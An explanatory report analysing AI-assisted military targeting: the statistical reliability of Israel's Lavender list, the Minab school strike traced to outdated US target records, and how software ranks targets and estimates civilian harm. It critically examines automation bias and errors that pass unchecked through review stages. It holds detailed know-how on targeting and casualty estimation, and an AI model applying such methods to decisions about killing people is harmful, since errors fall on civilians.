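P(known fighter | x) = c × P(fighter | x)

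and dividing by c gives the probability that analysts want. But known fighters are hardly ever a random fraction. An officer whom Abraham calls B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, and those were the people it now wanted Lavender to find. If the known fighters were mostly commanders and specialists, the software would look for people who communicate like commanders and specialists. A test on other known fighters would not reveal the problem, because they come from the same skewed group.

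Even a model trained on perfect labels can mistake civilians for fighters, because the two groups do many of the same things. A militant's brother, for example, will naturally be in the same family chat group. Abraham's sources said that Lavender sometimes flagged police officers, civil defence workers and relatives of militants because their communication patterns resembled those of militants. They said it also sometimes flagged residents who shared a name and nickname with an operative.

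War makes such overlaps larger. People who flee their homes change address, and people under bombardment lose, swap and lend phones. If civilians come to change addresses and phones as often as fighters do, the last two rows of the table no longer help distinguish the two groups. The person with all three features then has a 27% chance of being a fighter, but software that keeps its pre-war weights still gives 90%. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) raises the same concern about displaced people in Gaza, but also cites Human Rights Watch's caution that Lavender's exact inputs are not fully known. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded more generally that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

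Phone records can also lead to mistakes, because they describe a device and analysts have to infer who is using it. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a Hamas member had given his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man. The software then attached the member's history to the new user, who could get a very high score because the history was a fighter's.

Software can also misread the contents of messages. The Washington Post reports that an internal audit found some of the military's tools for processing Arabic were inaccurate and missed important slang. Hamas members often used the word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and one system could not distinguish those conversations from ones about fruit. The newspaper does not link these tools to Lavender's scores.

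### Reports and denials

The military set out its position in a 2024 statement, reproduced in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The table compares that statement and what the military told +972 with the two investigations.

| | Abraham | The Washington Post | Israeli military |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | Software that rates residents and marks suspected fighters | Software that scores people, developed in 2020 | A database for cross-checking intelligence sources |
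| Names on the list | About 37,000 at its peak, according to four sources | No number | Not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack |
| Errors | About 10% of names in an internal sample | No rate | No rate |
| Checks on a name | For junior suspects, about 20 seconds to confirm that the person was male | Three minutes to five hours for AI recommendations in general; sometimes only the person's sex, sometimes nothing | An independent examination by an analyst |

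The lecture and its slides are the strongest evidence, because an Israeli officer was describing his own unit's work. They show that by 2023 the unit had software that ranked people by their resemblance to known militants, but not whether this software was Lavender or how officers used its output after October 2023. The only public evidence on those points comes from the insiders' accounts, although both investigations reported that Lavender scored people and that officers sometimes checked only the target's sex.

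In its statement, the military denied using AI that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". This is hard to reconcile with the lecture, unless the military had stopped using the software or sees a difference between predicting that someone is a militant and ranking people by how likely it is. Calling Lavender a database does not resolve the conflict, since a database can store scores that another program has calculated. The military also denied that Lavender is a list of approved targets, which is compatible with what the officers alleged, that their superiors let them act on the names as though someone had confirmed them.

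Abraham's sources said that permission came about two weeks into the war. From then on, they said, officers dealing with alleged junior militants did not have to look at the raw intelligence or ask why the software had picked a person. The military replied that its directives require an analyst to verify that each target meets the legal definitions. Officers may not always have followed those directives, so the military's reply doesn't disprove the sources' accounts, though the accounts don't establish how common the practice was.

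The figure of 20 seconds comes from B.'s description of his own work. He spent that time checking that the target was a man, which he could often tell from a voice, on the assumption that the groups' military wings have no women. He did dozens of these checks a day and felt that he contributed nothing but a "stamp of approval". The 20 seconds covered only confirming who the target was, and an examination of the expected harm to civilians still followed.

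*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a study of how military cadets respond to advice from algorithms, says in a footnote that the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were likely incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. The only source it cites for this is Dwoskin's article, which supports it only in part. The article reports reviews of up to five hours, and says that officers needed one piece of human-derived intelligence to back up a Lavender prediction, down from two before the war. But it also quotes a person who said that the military first cut the checking in half, which he thought acceptable in war, and then "sometimes cut all the work". A soldier told the newspaper that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division had attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions.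 The article is therefore good evidence that reviews varied widely, but it gives little reason to doubt that some were very short.

Abraham's account also fits the idea that commanders set the level of confidence. His sources describe senior officers who accepted a known error rate and subordinates who moved the threshold. This matters for blame, because a brief review under such a policy is more the commanders' choice than the analyst's lapse.

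RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, written nearly nine months into the war, noted that outsiders could not fully verify the reports without access to the systems. That still appears to be true. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day*, published in October 2026, describes the 10% figure as an internal account of performance, not an independently audited error rate.

### What "90% accurate" could mean

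Before the military approved general use of the list, Abraham's sources said, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred names that Lavender had selected. They found that 90% of these people were affiliated with Hamas, which is the source of the 10% error rate. Because the sample came from the list, the 90% figure measures precision, the share of selected people who were correctly identified. If it held for all 37,000 names, 3,700 of them would be wrong.

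A sample of this size leaves some uncertainty. If it contained 300 names, the margin of error at the usual 95% level would be

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300) = 3.4 percentage points

so the true precision could be anywhere from roughly 87% to 93%, and the number of wrong names anywhere from about 2,500 to 5,000.

Readers often take "90% accurate" to mean something else, namely that the software is right about nine people in ten whether they are fighters or not. Recall would then be 90%, and so would specificity, the share of non-fighters whom the software correctly leaves off the list. In the population of 1,000,000 with 30,000 fighters, the software would list

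0.9 × 30,000 = 27,000 fighters

0.1 × 970,000 = 97,000 other people

and the precision would be 27,000 / 124,000, or about 22%. Nearly four out of five people on the list would not be fighters. The cause is the low base rate, as it was with the launchers. To make 90% of the listed names correct while still finding 27,000 fighters, the software could wrongly list only 3,000 of the 970,000 others, which requires a specificity of 99.7%. These population figures are illustrative.

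Even if the 90% figure is a precision, its meaning depends on what the checkers counted as correct. Abraham describes the sample as measuring affiliation with Hamas, whereas B. took the remaining 10% to be people outside its military wing, which is a different standard. If the checkers used the same loose definition as the training data, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result. They may also have relied on the same intelligence that produced the score, in which case both the software and the checker could misidentify someone who had acquired another person's phone.

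The sample also measured the list at only one threshold, and the threshold changed. B. said that superiors shouted at officers to bring more targets, and that on days when too few people scored above the usual threshold, they attacked people with lower scores. At times a wider definition of a Hamas operative added police and civil defence staff, though he thought it would be a shame to waste bombs on them. The number of people on the list kept changing, and 37,000 was its peak.

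Lowering the score threshold usually adds people who are less likely to be fighters than those already on the list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a list of 20,000 names is 90% correct, and that officers add 17,000 people with lower scores, of whom 60% are fighters. The number of wrong names rises from 2,000 to 8,800, and precision falls from 90% to 76%. If a population contains only 30,000 fighters, a list of 37,000 people must include at least 7,000 who are not fighters, however good the software is.

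Checking that a person is male removes some of these errors. If the software wrongly listed as many women as men, the check would remove half of the errors. But it cannot detect the error B. called the most common, in which a phone passes from one man to another.

Some officers defended the list. One said that in war there is no time to build a full case against every junior militant, so the military accepts the software's margin of error, including the risk of killing civilians or attacking the wrong person. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His concern is reasonable, since grief and anger can affect an analyst's judgement. But justifying the use of Lavender on this basis would require comparing its error rate with that of analysts doing the same job, and neither investigation gives that comparison. A second analyst can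 also check the work of both the software and an angry soldier, so the military does not have to rely on either alone.

### Finding the listed men at home

To strike a person on a list, an air force must also know where he is. According to Abraham's sources, the military linked people in Gaza to their family homes and tracked them with several programs, including one it called "Where's Daddy?". The programs followed thousands of people at once and alerted a targeting officer when a listed man entered his house. The officer could then mark the house for bombing.

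In the first two weeks, the sources said, officers entered several thousand names, including members of Hamas's elite Nukhba force, its anti-tank fighters and anyone who had entered Israel on 7 October. Within weeks they were entering everyone Lavender had marked. One source said he had added about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped, and that in hindsight this seemed a serious decision for someone of his rank. The military denies having had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

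Tracking adds a second source of error. If 90% of listed men are fighters, and 80% of those the software places at home are still there when the bomb lands, then 72% of strikes reach a fighter, provided the two kinds of error are unrelated. The 80% is an assumption, but officers said such tracking errors did happen. One recalled a target who was at home at eight in the evening. When the air force bombed the house at three in the morning, he had already moved with his family to another house, and two other families with children were in the one that was bombed. Some officers checked the location again before a strike, while others relied on the man having been there in the last few hours.

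The Washington Post describes another way of confirming that a listed person was at home. Soldiers obtained live photographs of people inside their houses and used facial recognition to compare the photographs with pictures of Hamas members in the Lavender database. The matches seemed accurate to the soldier who described the method, but some of his colleagues worried because a match confirmed only who the man was, and nobody had confirmed that he was still an active member.

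In earlier wars, Israeli intelligence staff checked after a strike on a person whether the target had died and how many civilians had died with him, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. Abraham's sources said that staff skipped this check for low-ranking men on AI-generated lists to save time, and often did not know whether the target was dead. By skipping it, the military gave up its best opportunity to find out whether the 10% figure was right. The sources also said that by the time Abraham's report appeared in April 2024, the military had stopped mass-producing low-ranking targets for attack at home, partly because of American pressure and partly because most houses in Gaza were already damaged or destroyed.

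### Membership and the right to attack

Lavender reportedly estimated how likely it was that a person belonged to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. According to the military's statement, IHL permits attacks on people who belong to an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or who participate directly in hostilities. A high score resembles evidence of membership, but the software's category differs from the legal one.

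The differences depend partly on a legal dispute over who counts as a member of an armed group. The ICRC's 2009 guidance limits membership to people whose continuous function is to fight, which would exclude someone who only keeps the group's accounts. The military's statement contains no such limit. A developer who trains software to find "members" therefore has to adopt one of these views, whether or not a lawyer has looked at the training data. Under either view, working for a government that Hamas runs does not make a civil servant a fighter. Civilians who take part in fighting lose their protection only while they do so, and a feature calculated from a year of phone records is a poor way to establish what someone is doing now.

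Legal status can also change suddenly. A fighter who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight can no longer be lawfully attacked, but his old messages and contacts will keep his score high. A fighter who never uses a phone may score only 10 and still be a lawful target.

Calibration does not solve this problem. If ten men each have a score of 90 and the scores are perfectly calibrated for lawful targets, on average nine of the men may lawfully be attacked, but the scores cannot show which ones. One of Abraham's sources said that "mistakes were treated statistically" and that officers went ahead if the list as a whole was good enough. The law requires attackers to assess each man separately. Because they are aiming at the tenth man, killing him is not incidental harm that they can weigh against the military advantage of killing the other nine. The rule of distinction and the duty to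 verify targets protect him.

IHL does not require certainty or set a percentage that would be enough. Commanders have always acted on evidence that might be wrong, such as an informant's word, and a reasonable mistake is not necessarily a violation. An informant who is right nine times out of ten is still better evidence than a score of 90, because an analyst can ask him what he saw the suspect do and look for a second source that could contradict him. The score is based on whether other people with similar records turned out to be fighters. Adding more features of the same kind may make scores more accurate on average without supplying any evidence about the individual's role. An intercepted order to fire a rocket would be such evidence if the analyst could also establish who was speaking.

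Critics have gone further in 2026. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak on the German news site netzpolitik.org, presents an analysis that finds Lavender in violation of IHL. *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, +972 Magazine, 2026) argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. How far such charges hold for a particular strike depends on what was done to check the target between the listing and the attack, which is disputed. If an analyst independently examined the man's role, as the military says its rules require, the score served as a lead, but if an officer only listened for a male voice, nobody had determined that the man was a lawful target.

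## Keeping records of buildings and sites accurate

A naval base is easier to keep track of than a truck or a person who swaps phones, because it stays in one place. Armed forces can therefore study such sites years before a war and keep the results on file. But a building's use may change without its file being updated. A missile aimed at the recorded coordinates, which are still exact, will then hit something that is no longer a military objective.

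### From satellite image to target record

A record starts with evidence, usually satellite images combined with intercepted signals or informants' reports. If analysts conclude that a compound belongs to an enemy's navy, they create a database entry with its name, position and function. In the US system, the entry gets a number from the Basic Encyclopedia, an index of installations around the world. Planners then add aim points, the exact spots that weapons should hit. One number can cover a whole compound. If one building in it gets a new user, the building's aim point stays in the file until somebody removes it.

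Several organisations share responsibility for the entry. According to The New York Times (2026), the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, supplies a "target coding" that classifies the site. Officers at the regional command work out the coordinates and are responsible for checking what the DIA sent them. If the DIA's data is old, they should update it with satellite images from the NGA. Staff also compare the entry with the no-strike list, vet it if the commander asks, and validate it.

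Even a correct record needs regular review. Suppose that 1% of the sites in a database change their function each year. After ten years without review, the share of entries that are still correct is

0.99^10 = 90.4%

so about 96 of every 1,000 entries are wrong. The 1% is an assumption, and few of the changes would involve a school, but a small yearly rate adds up if nobody looks.

Reviews take a long time, and staff tend to start them after a crisis has begun. *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (Bloomberg, in the Los Angeles Times, June 2026) reports that in the mid-2010s, some US targeting data on Syria and other low-priority places turned out to be 10 or 20 years old, and intelligence staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. The story adds that when relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, the military had several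 thousand outdated targets there and needed more than a year to update the critical information.

### MIDB and its delayed replacement

The official US records are in MIDB, the Modernized Integrated Database, which dates from the 1980s and often relies on people to type in data. It contains the national target lists, the no-strike lists and basic intelligence on installations, forces and population centres. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found "long-standing deficiencies" in MIDB and judged it "unable to meet current needs".

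The Pentagon is replacing MIDB with the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), which will automate more of the work. MARS is years behind schedule, and the military now runs both systems. The Los Angeles Times reports that a non-public targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, still treats MIDB as the authoritative source.

Analysts who study satellite images often write their remarks in programs other than MIDB. At least two of these programs have historically had no link to MIDB, so remarks written there change the target record only if somebody copies them over.

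Checking a target against the no-strike list does not solve this problem, because the check identifies a school only if someone has already listed it as one. In the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, Wes Bryant, who joined the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2024, says people there knew the list was out of date. He says the centre stopped updating it after defence secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff.

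### The Gospel

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), Israel's best-known software for fixed sites, suggests new targets among buildings and other structures from which the military believes militants operate, whereas Lavender lists people. The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) describes the Gospel as analysing buildings and terrain. A former Israeli military leader told the Washington Post that image recognition could detect tiny changes in years of satellite pictures of Gaza, such as traces of a buried rocket launcher or a new tunnel under farmland, and that it cut a week's work to 30 minutes. An analyst examines the proposal before a higher-ranking officer adds it to the target bank.

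The software's main attraction is its speed. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said the military had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, but with the software it produced 100 in one day and attacked half of them. Each building identified as a target also adds a record that somebody has to keep up to date.

The Israeli military said in late 2023 that its goal was a complete match between the Gospel's recommendation and the analyst's identification. But if both rely on the same old report of weapons in a basement, they will match whether or not the weapons are still there. There appear to be no public figures on how often the Gospel's recommendations were wrong.

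### A school in a former naval compound

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, American forces hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The school was on the same block as a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and its building had once been part of that base.

Satellite images show that the building and the base formed a single compound in 2013, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The New York Times found further signs of civilian use: the watchtowers were gone, there were three public entrances, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were blue and pink. The school's exact opening date is unclear.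 Some pupils were children of Guard officers and others came from local families, but all were protected as civilians.

People could also find the school without satellites. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* notes that Reuters came across it in Iranian business listings.

In 2019, a US analyst examining possible targets in Iran noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to MIDB. Other staff reviewed the building several times over the following years, but nobody corrected the database. Accounts differ slightly on what the analyst found. The Los Angeles Times describes a remark about changes, while an official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school. The New York Times reported earlier that the analyst told one other person. In a letter to Hegseth (Kaine (2026)), Senator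 Tim Kaine complained that the military kept "revalidating" the school as a target and asked what formal procedures analysts have for reporting such concerns.

Targeting staff reportedly used images that were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. By then, the fence had been up for roughly three years and the analyst had already seen the change. If these dates are right, the images contained at least some of the evidence, and the failure was that nobody compared them with the database label. Newer images would have helped only if someone had made that comparison.

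### More than a thousand targets in a few days

The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first assault, and talks with Iran collapsed shortly before it. Bloomberg published an investigation of the Pentagon's inquiry in September. According to The New Indian Express's summary of it, staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days, work that would normally take much longer.

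The staff updated records of mobile and more threatening targets first, according to a CNN report of 7 July recounted in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). This order was sensible, since a missile launcher's position can be out of date within hours, but analysts did not get through all the records before the attack began. The DIA had also given the IRGC's naval sites less attention in earlier years because it had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea.

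CNN found that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about intelligence that needed rechecking, and that senior commanders set these alerts aside. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that two of CNN's three sources gave "expediency" as the reason and said that the decision contributed directly to the strike. Much of the intelligence on the opening targets was more than ten years old, so the alerts probably applied to a large part of the list. Commanders could not have learned from the alerts which old record was wrong, but they could have postponed the attacks on fixed sites that nobody had checked. Ships and crews might have left a naval base in the meantime, but the buildings would still have been there a week later.

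Staff might also have caught the mistake in vetting, which is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be "unthinkable" to skip vetting before the opening day of a campaign. US Central Command, which ran the operation, reviewed its targets, but it is unclear whether anyone started the formal vetting process, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

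Central Command's civilian-harm team did not look at the site either, according to Bloomberg's sources. Such teams help draw up no-strike lists and make sure that targets are military (Michigan Public, 2026). Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one.

### The strike and the number of dead

The attack came on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran around 9:40 a.m., and the school's staff called parents and asked them to collect their children. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. One father picked up his son, drove off and heard the explosions ten minutes later. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* puts the number of pupils in the school at the time between 170 and 264.

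The number of missiles is uncertain. Just Security describes three that struck the compound, and Hindustan Times, citing Bloomberg, reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), a radio interview about an investigation by Drop Site News, mentions at least two direct hits. The Associated Press could not verify a number.

Counts of the dead differ too. Iranian state media gave the highest, 168 children and 14 adults, according to a CNN report of 16 July (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Minab's prosecutor gave a total of 156 in April. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) lists the 156 as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and the unborn child of a teacher. Amnesty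 International published the same total. Airwars, a London group that monitors conflicts, spent months identifying victims by name.

| Who counted | Dead | Children | Reported by |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Iranian officials, in March | at least 175 | most of them | The New York Times |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 | Cohen |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 | DeCamp |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 | Straight Arrow News |
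| Drop Site News | at least 156 | 120 | WBOI |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | at least 123 | Associated Press |

The Airwars count is the best documented, because the group identified 157 victims. The state media figure may count 14 adults twice, because the Associated Press describes the 168 that state media reported as the total, not the number of children. Several reports call the school a girls' school, but the prosecutor's list has 73 boys and 47 girls.

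By 11 March, a preliminary US military inquiry had found that the United States was responsible for the school strike, and that Central Command had based the coordinates on outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. A general from outside the command submitted a report in April. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cited officials who said the investigation had been almost complete for months. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not released its findings on 26 November, more than three weeks after the elections.

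Most public information about the inquiry therefore comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may want to blame another agency or software. Bloomberg also reported both the June and September accounts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate newsrooms.

Hindustan Times reports that a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a separate strike that killed 22 people in the town of Lamerd. The finding is not binding, and a criminal court would need stronger proof. Human Rights Watch (2026) stresses the duty to verify targets, and the business listings and the 2019 remark suggest that verifying the Minab site would not have been difficult.

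### What AI contributed

Five people confirmed to the Washington Post, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that US forces used the Maven Smart System throughout the campaign. But no published evidence shows that AI classified the school as a military building. The false classification was in the data that the DIA supplied. The blogger dolos guesses in *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* that planners put an aim point on the building when it was still part of the base and filed it in a plan for war with Iran. This guess fits the dates.

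Officials told The New York Times in March that investigators had considered whether AI models or other programs were to blame. They thought this unlikely and described the mistake as a common kind of human error in war. Semafor, whose sources also blamed people, argued that AI would probably not have made this error because software can take in far more images and public information than analysts can. That is plausible if somebody has set the software to look for such changes, but there is no public sign that anyone had done so for Minab.

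In Bloomberg's September investigation, officials said that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes the software, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true if Maven was not designed to find outdated records but its users assumed that it was. Palantir has since built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target, which suggests that the earlier version could not fully do this.

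It is unclear from the reports whether the alerts that CNN described appeared in Maven. If they did, the software did warn about old records, and commanders overrode the warnings. Otherwise, the military was dismissing warnings in one system while some of its staff expected them from another.

Some accounts go beyond this evidence. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* calls AI's part in the strike unclear, but says the school was on "an AI-generated target list". The Decoder writes that Anthropic's language model Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets.

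It is not publicly known whether Maven proposed the school or raised its rank, what it displayed about the site, or how long anyone looked at it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but amplifies existing failures. It is also unclear whether the speed of AI made a difference. If Central Command could not have prepared 1,000 targets in time without AI, it would have had to delay the assault or attack fewer sites, and the school might have survived. But if the building was already in an old war plan, staff could have attacked it on the first day without AI.

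### How errors pass from one stage to the next

Suppose a target goes through five stages, in which staff interpret the images, make the database entry, set the coordinates, compare the entry with the no-strike list and validate the target. If each stage is 95% reliable and the failures are independent, the chance of getting through all five without an error is

0.95^5 = 77.4%

Of 1,000 targets, about 226 would have at least one error. Many of these errors might be harmless, such as a misspelt name, but small error rates build up quickly when no later stage corrects the mistakes.

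Later stages are supposed to correct mistakes, however, and they are much more likely to do so when reviewers check independently. If five reviewers examine separate evidence, and each has an 80% chance of noticing that a supposed naval building is a school, the chance that they all miss it is 0.2^5, or about 1 in 3,000.

This protection disappears if the reviewers all work from the same false record. A lawyer who asks whether an enemy naval facility is a military objective will correctly answer yes. A weapons specialist will choose a missile suited to a building of that size. Both have done their jobs properly without learning anything about who is inside. The table assumes that a reviewer who examines new evidence has an 80% chance of spotting the school, and that one who only consults the record has no chance.

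| Reviewers out of five who examine new evidence | Chance that the school passes every review |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 5 | 0.03% |

One person who checks a recent photograph therefore provides better evidence than any number of colleagues who reread the file. The New Indian Express lists intelligence personnel, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders among those who reviewed the Minab target, and says that confidence in its military classification stayed high throughout. The reviewers may have taken one another's approvals as confirmation. An approval raises the odds that a site is military only if the reviewer would have been less likely to approve a school. Someone who checks only the record is equally likely to approve either, so their approval leaves the odds unchanged.

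The figure of 77% is also wrong when the stages share a record. If the same 5% of targets fail at every stage because their records are false, 95% of the targets are correct at the end, rather than 77%. But every stage agrees on the 50 wrong targets out of the 1,000, and nothing in their files distinguishes them from the other 950.

New evidence may not correct a false record if reviewers interpret it to fit that record. Lawfare warns that the speed of AI-supported decisions can amplify this confirmation bias. A sports field could indicate that a site is a school, but military bases can have them too, so an analyst who expects a base may see nothing odd. Software that takes the site's function from MIDB will repeat an error there, even if it displays many other sources, and people tend to trust software more than its accuracy warrants.

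The same kind of failure happened in 1999, long before Maven, when the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the air strike killed three Chinese citizens. George Tenet, then the agency's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because staff were spread thin.

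Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from unchallenged false assumptions. He said AI can speed up this kind of error if it merely copies what the military already does. He thinks the most important step is to check the results afterwards.

After Minab, the military completed the first two stages of its damage assessment within a week. The third, in which analysts review all relevant imagery and other intelligence, had not begun by early July, according to Cohen. A US official said the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage. But Cohen's sources said Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from their interviews, although the information could have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes. US and Israeli forces had hit 13,000 targets in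 the war's first month, and some of the American targets presumably came from records as old as the one for Minab.

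## Ranking targets and presenting options to commanders

Before the war with Iran, US staff had more target records than they could check, so they updated the records of mobile and threatening targets first. Armed forces have to rank targets because they never have enough analysts, aircraft or munitions for all of them. Software now does part of the ranking and proposes which aircraft or battery should attack each target.

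### From a commander's aims to a score

Ranking starts from what the commander wants to achieve. If the aim is to hold a river crossing for three days, staff set criteria that rank enemy artillery within range of the crossing well above a fuel depot whose loss would not affect the enemy for a week. US Army staffs traditionally write such choices into a high-payoff target list, which names the kinds of target whose loss would help the plan most. They also set standards for how precise and how recent a report must be before anyone acts on it.

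Militaries scored targets before they had AI. US special forces, for example, use a method called CARVER, in which planners rate each target on six criteria, such as how much the enemy depends on it and how fast the enemy could repair it, and add up the points. Planners can score twenty targets this way on paper, while software can score thousands and update the scores whenever new sensor data arrives. The weight that someone once chose for a criterion therefore affects far more decisions.

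Some of the inputs are measurements, and others depend on what the commander cares about.

| Input | Factual part | Judgement of value |
|---|---|---|
| Available means | Distance, flight time, fuel and weapons on board, which staff can measure | How much a faster attack is worth |
| Certainty | An estimate of whether the target is what the record claims, which staff can check later | How much certainty is enough |
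| Urgency | A prediction of when the target will move or fire | How much it matters if the target gets away |
| Military value | A prediction of how the enemy would cope without the target | Which of the commander's aims come first |
| Civilian harm | An estimate of how many people are nearby and what the weapon would do to them | How much harm the military advantage could justify, within the law |

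Software usually has to convert these inputs to a common scale, such as 0 to 1, before it can combine them. Nobody can then tell from the number alone whether a 0.9 came from a tested detector or one officer's opinion.

### Two targets, four rankings

Suppose target A is a suspected command post, with a score of 0.9 for military value and 0.6 for certainty. Target B is an artillery piece that analysts have seen clearly, and it scores 0.6 for value and 0.95 for certainty. The simplest way to rank them is a weighted sum:

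score = w × value + (1 − w) × certainty

where w is the weight on value. The table compares two choices of w with two other common rules.

| Rule | Target A | Target B | First |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Weights of 0.7 for value and 0.3 for certainty | 0.81 | 0.705 | A |
| Weights of 0.4 for value and 0.6 for certainty | 0.72 | 0.81 | B |
| Value multiplied by certainty | 0.54 | 0.57 | B |
| Certainty of at least 0.8 required, then rank by value | off the list | 0.6 | B |

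The two targets swap places in the ranking when w passes 0.54, even though neither target has changed. Whoever sets w therefore makes part of the decision. That person may be a commander, a staff officer or a programmer choosing a default value.

A weighted sum of value and certainty lets high value make up for doubt. With weights of 0.7 for value and 0.3 for certainty, a target with a value of 1.0 and a certainty of only 0.4 scores 0.82 and can rank first, even though it is probably something else. This does not fit the law well, because attackers must do what is feasible to verify a target, however valuable it would be. Requiring a minimum level of certainty fits better, but it could remove this target from the list even though it may be the enemy's headquarters.

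Staff can avoid this problem by keeping two rankings, one for attack and one for further observation. B ranks higher for attack, but the next drone is better sent to A, because more information about A could change a decision that matters. If staff use one list for both purposes, they will either propose attacks on doubtful targets or leave the most important doubts unresolved.

The formulas in military systems are mostly secret, so the public does not know how they weigh value against certainty, or whether they use a sum.

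### What the cut-off removes

Suppose that software ranks 400 candidate targets and staff have time to review only the top 50. A reviewer may notice if number 12 is a mistake, but nobody will notice if number 51 should have been number 3, because nobody looks at it.

Leaving targets off the list can also endanger civilians. When attackers can choose between several military objectives offering a similar advantage, IHL requires them to choose the one expected to endanger civilians least. A commander might be able to stop a supply convoy by bombing either a railway station in a town or an empty bridge ten kilometres away. If the list stops at 50 targets and the bridge is ranked 51st, the commander will see only the station and may approve bombing it without knowing there was a safer option.

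The targets at the top are also likely to be less valuable than their scores imply. Suppose 100 candidates all have a true value of 0.5, and the software's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The ten highest estimates will average about 0.67, and all of the excess is error. The effect is weaker when true values differ, but sorting by an uncertain score still pushes overestimates toward the top. A reviewer should therefore be more suspicious of the first target on a long list than of one with the same score on a short list.

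A force could look for such problems by reviewing a random sample of targets below the cut-off and showing commanders how the order changes under other weights. In the example, a commander who saw that A and B swap places at a weight of 0.54 would know that their order depends on the weights chosen.

### Software estimates of civilian harm

Programs that estimate civilian harm combine a model of the weapon with a guess about where people are. In its basic form, the calculation divides the area around the aim point into zones and adds up

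expected deaths = sum over zones of (people in the zone × chance that a person there dies)

Weapons trials provide fairly good evidence for the second factor, since a bomb of a given size behaves much the same each time, though walls and soil affect the result. The number of people is harder to establish. US planners have used reference tables that give the usual number of occupants for each type of building by day and by night. If the target record has the wrong building type, as it did at Minab, the table gives the wrong number.

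Abraham's sources described a cruder method in Gaza. They said the Israeli military took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of residents thought to have left the neighbourhood. If half had left, a house where ten people had lived was counted as holding five. The sources said that, to save time, nobody watched the house to check who was there. One recalled the bombing of a house where several families had been sheltering together.

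Applying an area's evacuation rate equally to every house can give wrong estimates even if the rate is exactly right. For example, if 100 houses have ten residents each and half the people leave, 50 houses will be empty and 50 will still hold ten people, because families tend to leave together. The software reports five people in every house, which gives the correct total of 500 but the wrong number for each house. If commanders allow attacks that would kill up to five civilians, all 100 houses fall within the limit, including the 50 where ten people are at home. If the 500 people who left have moved in with relatives in the next district, the houses there will hold more people than the records show.

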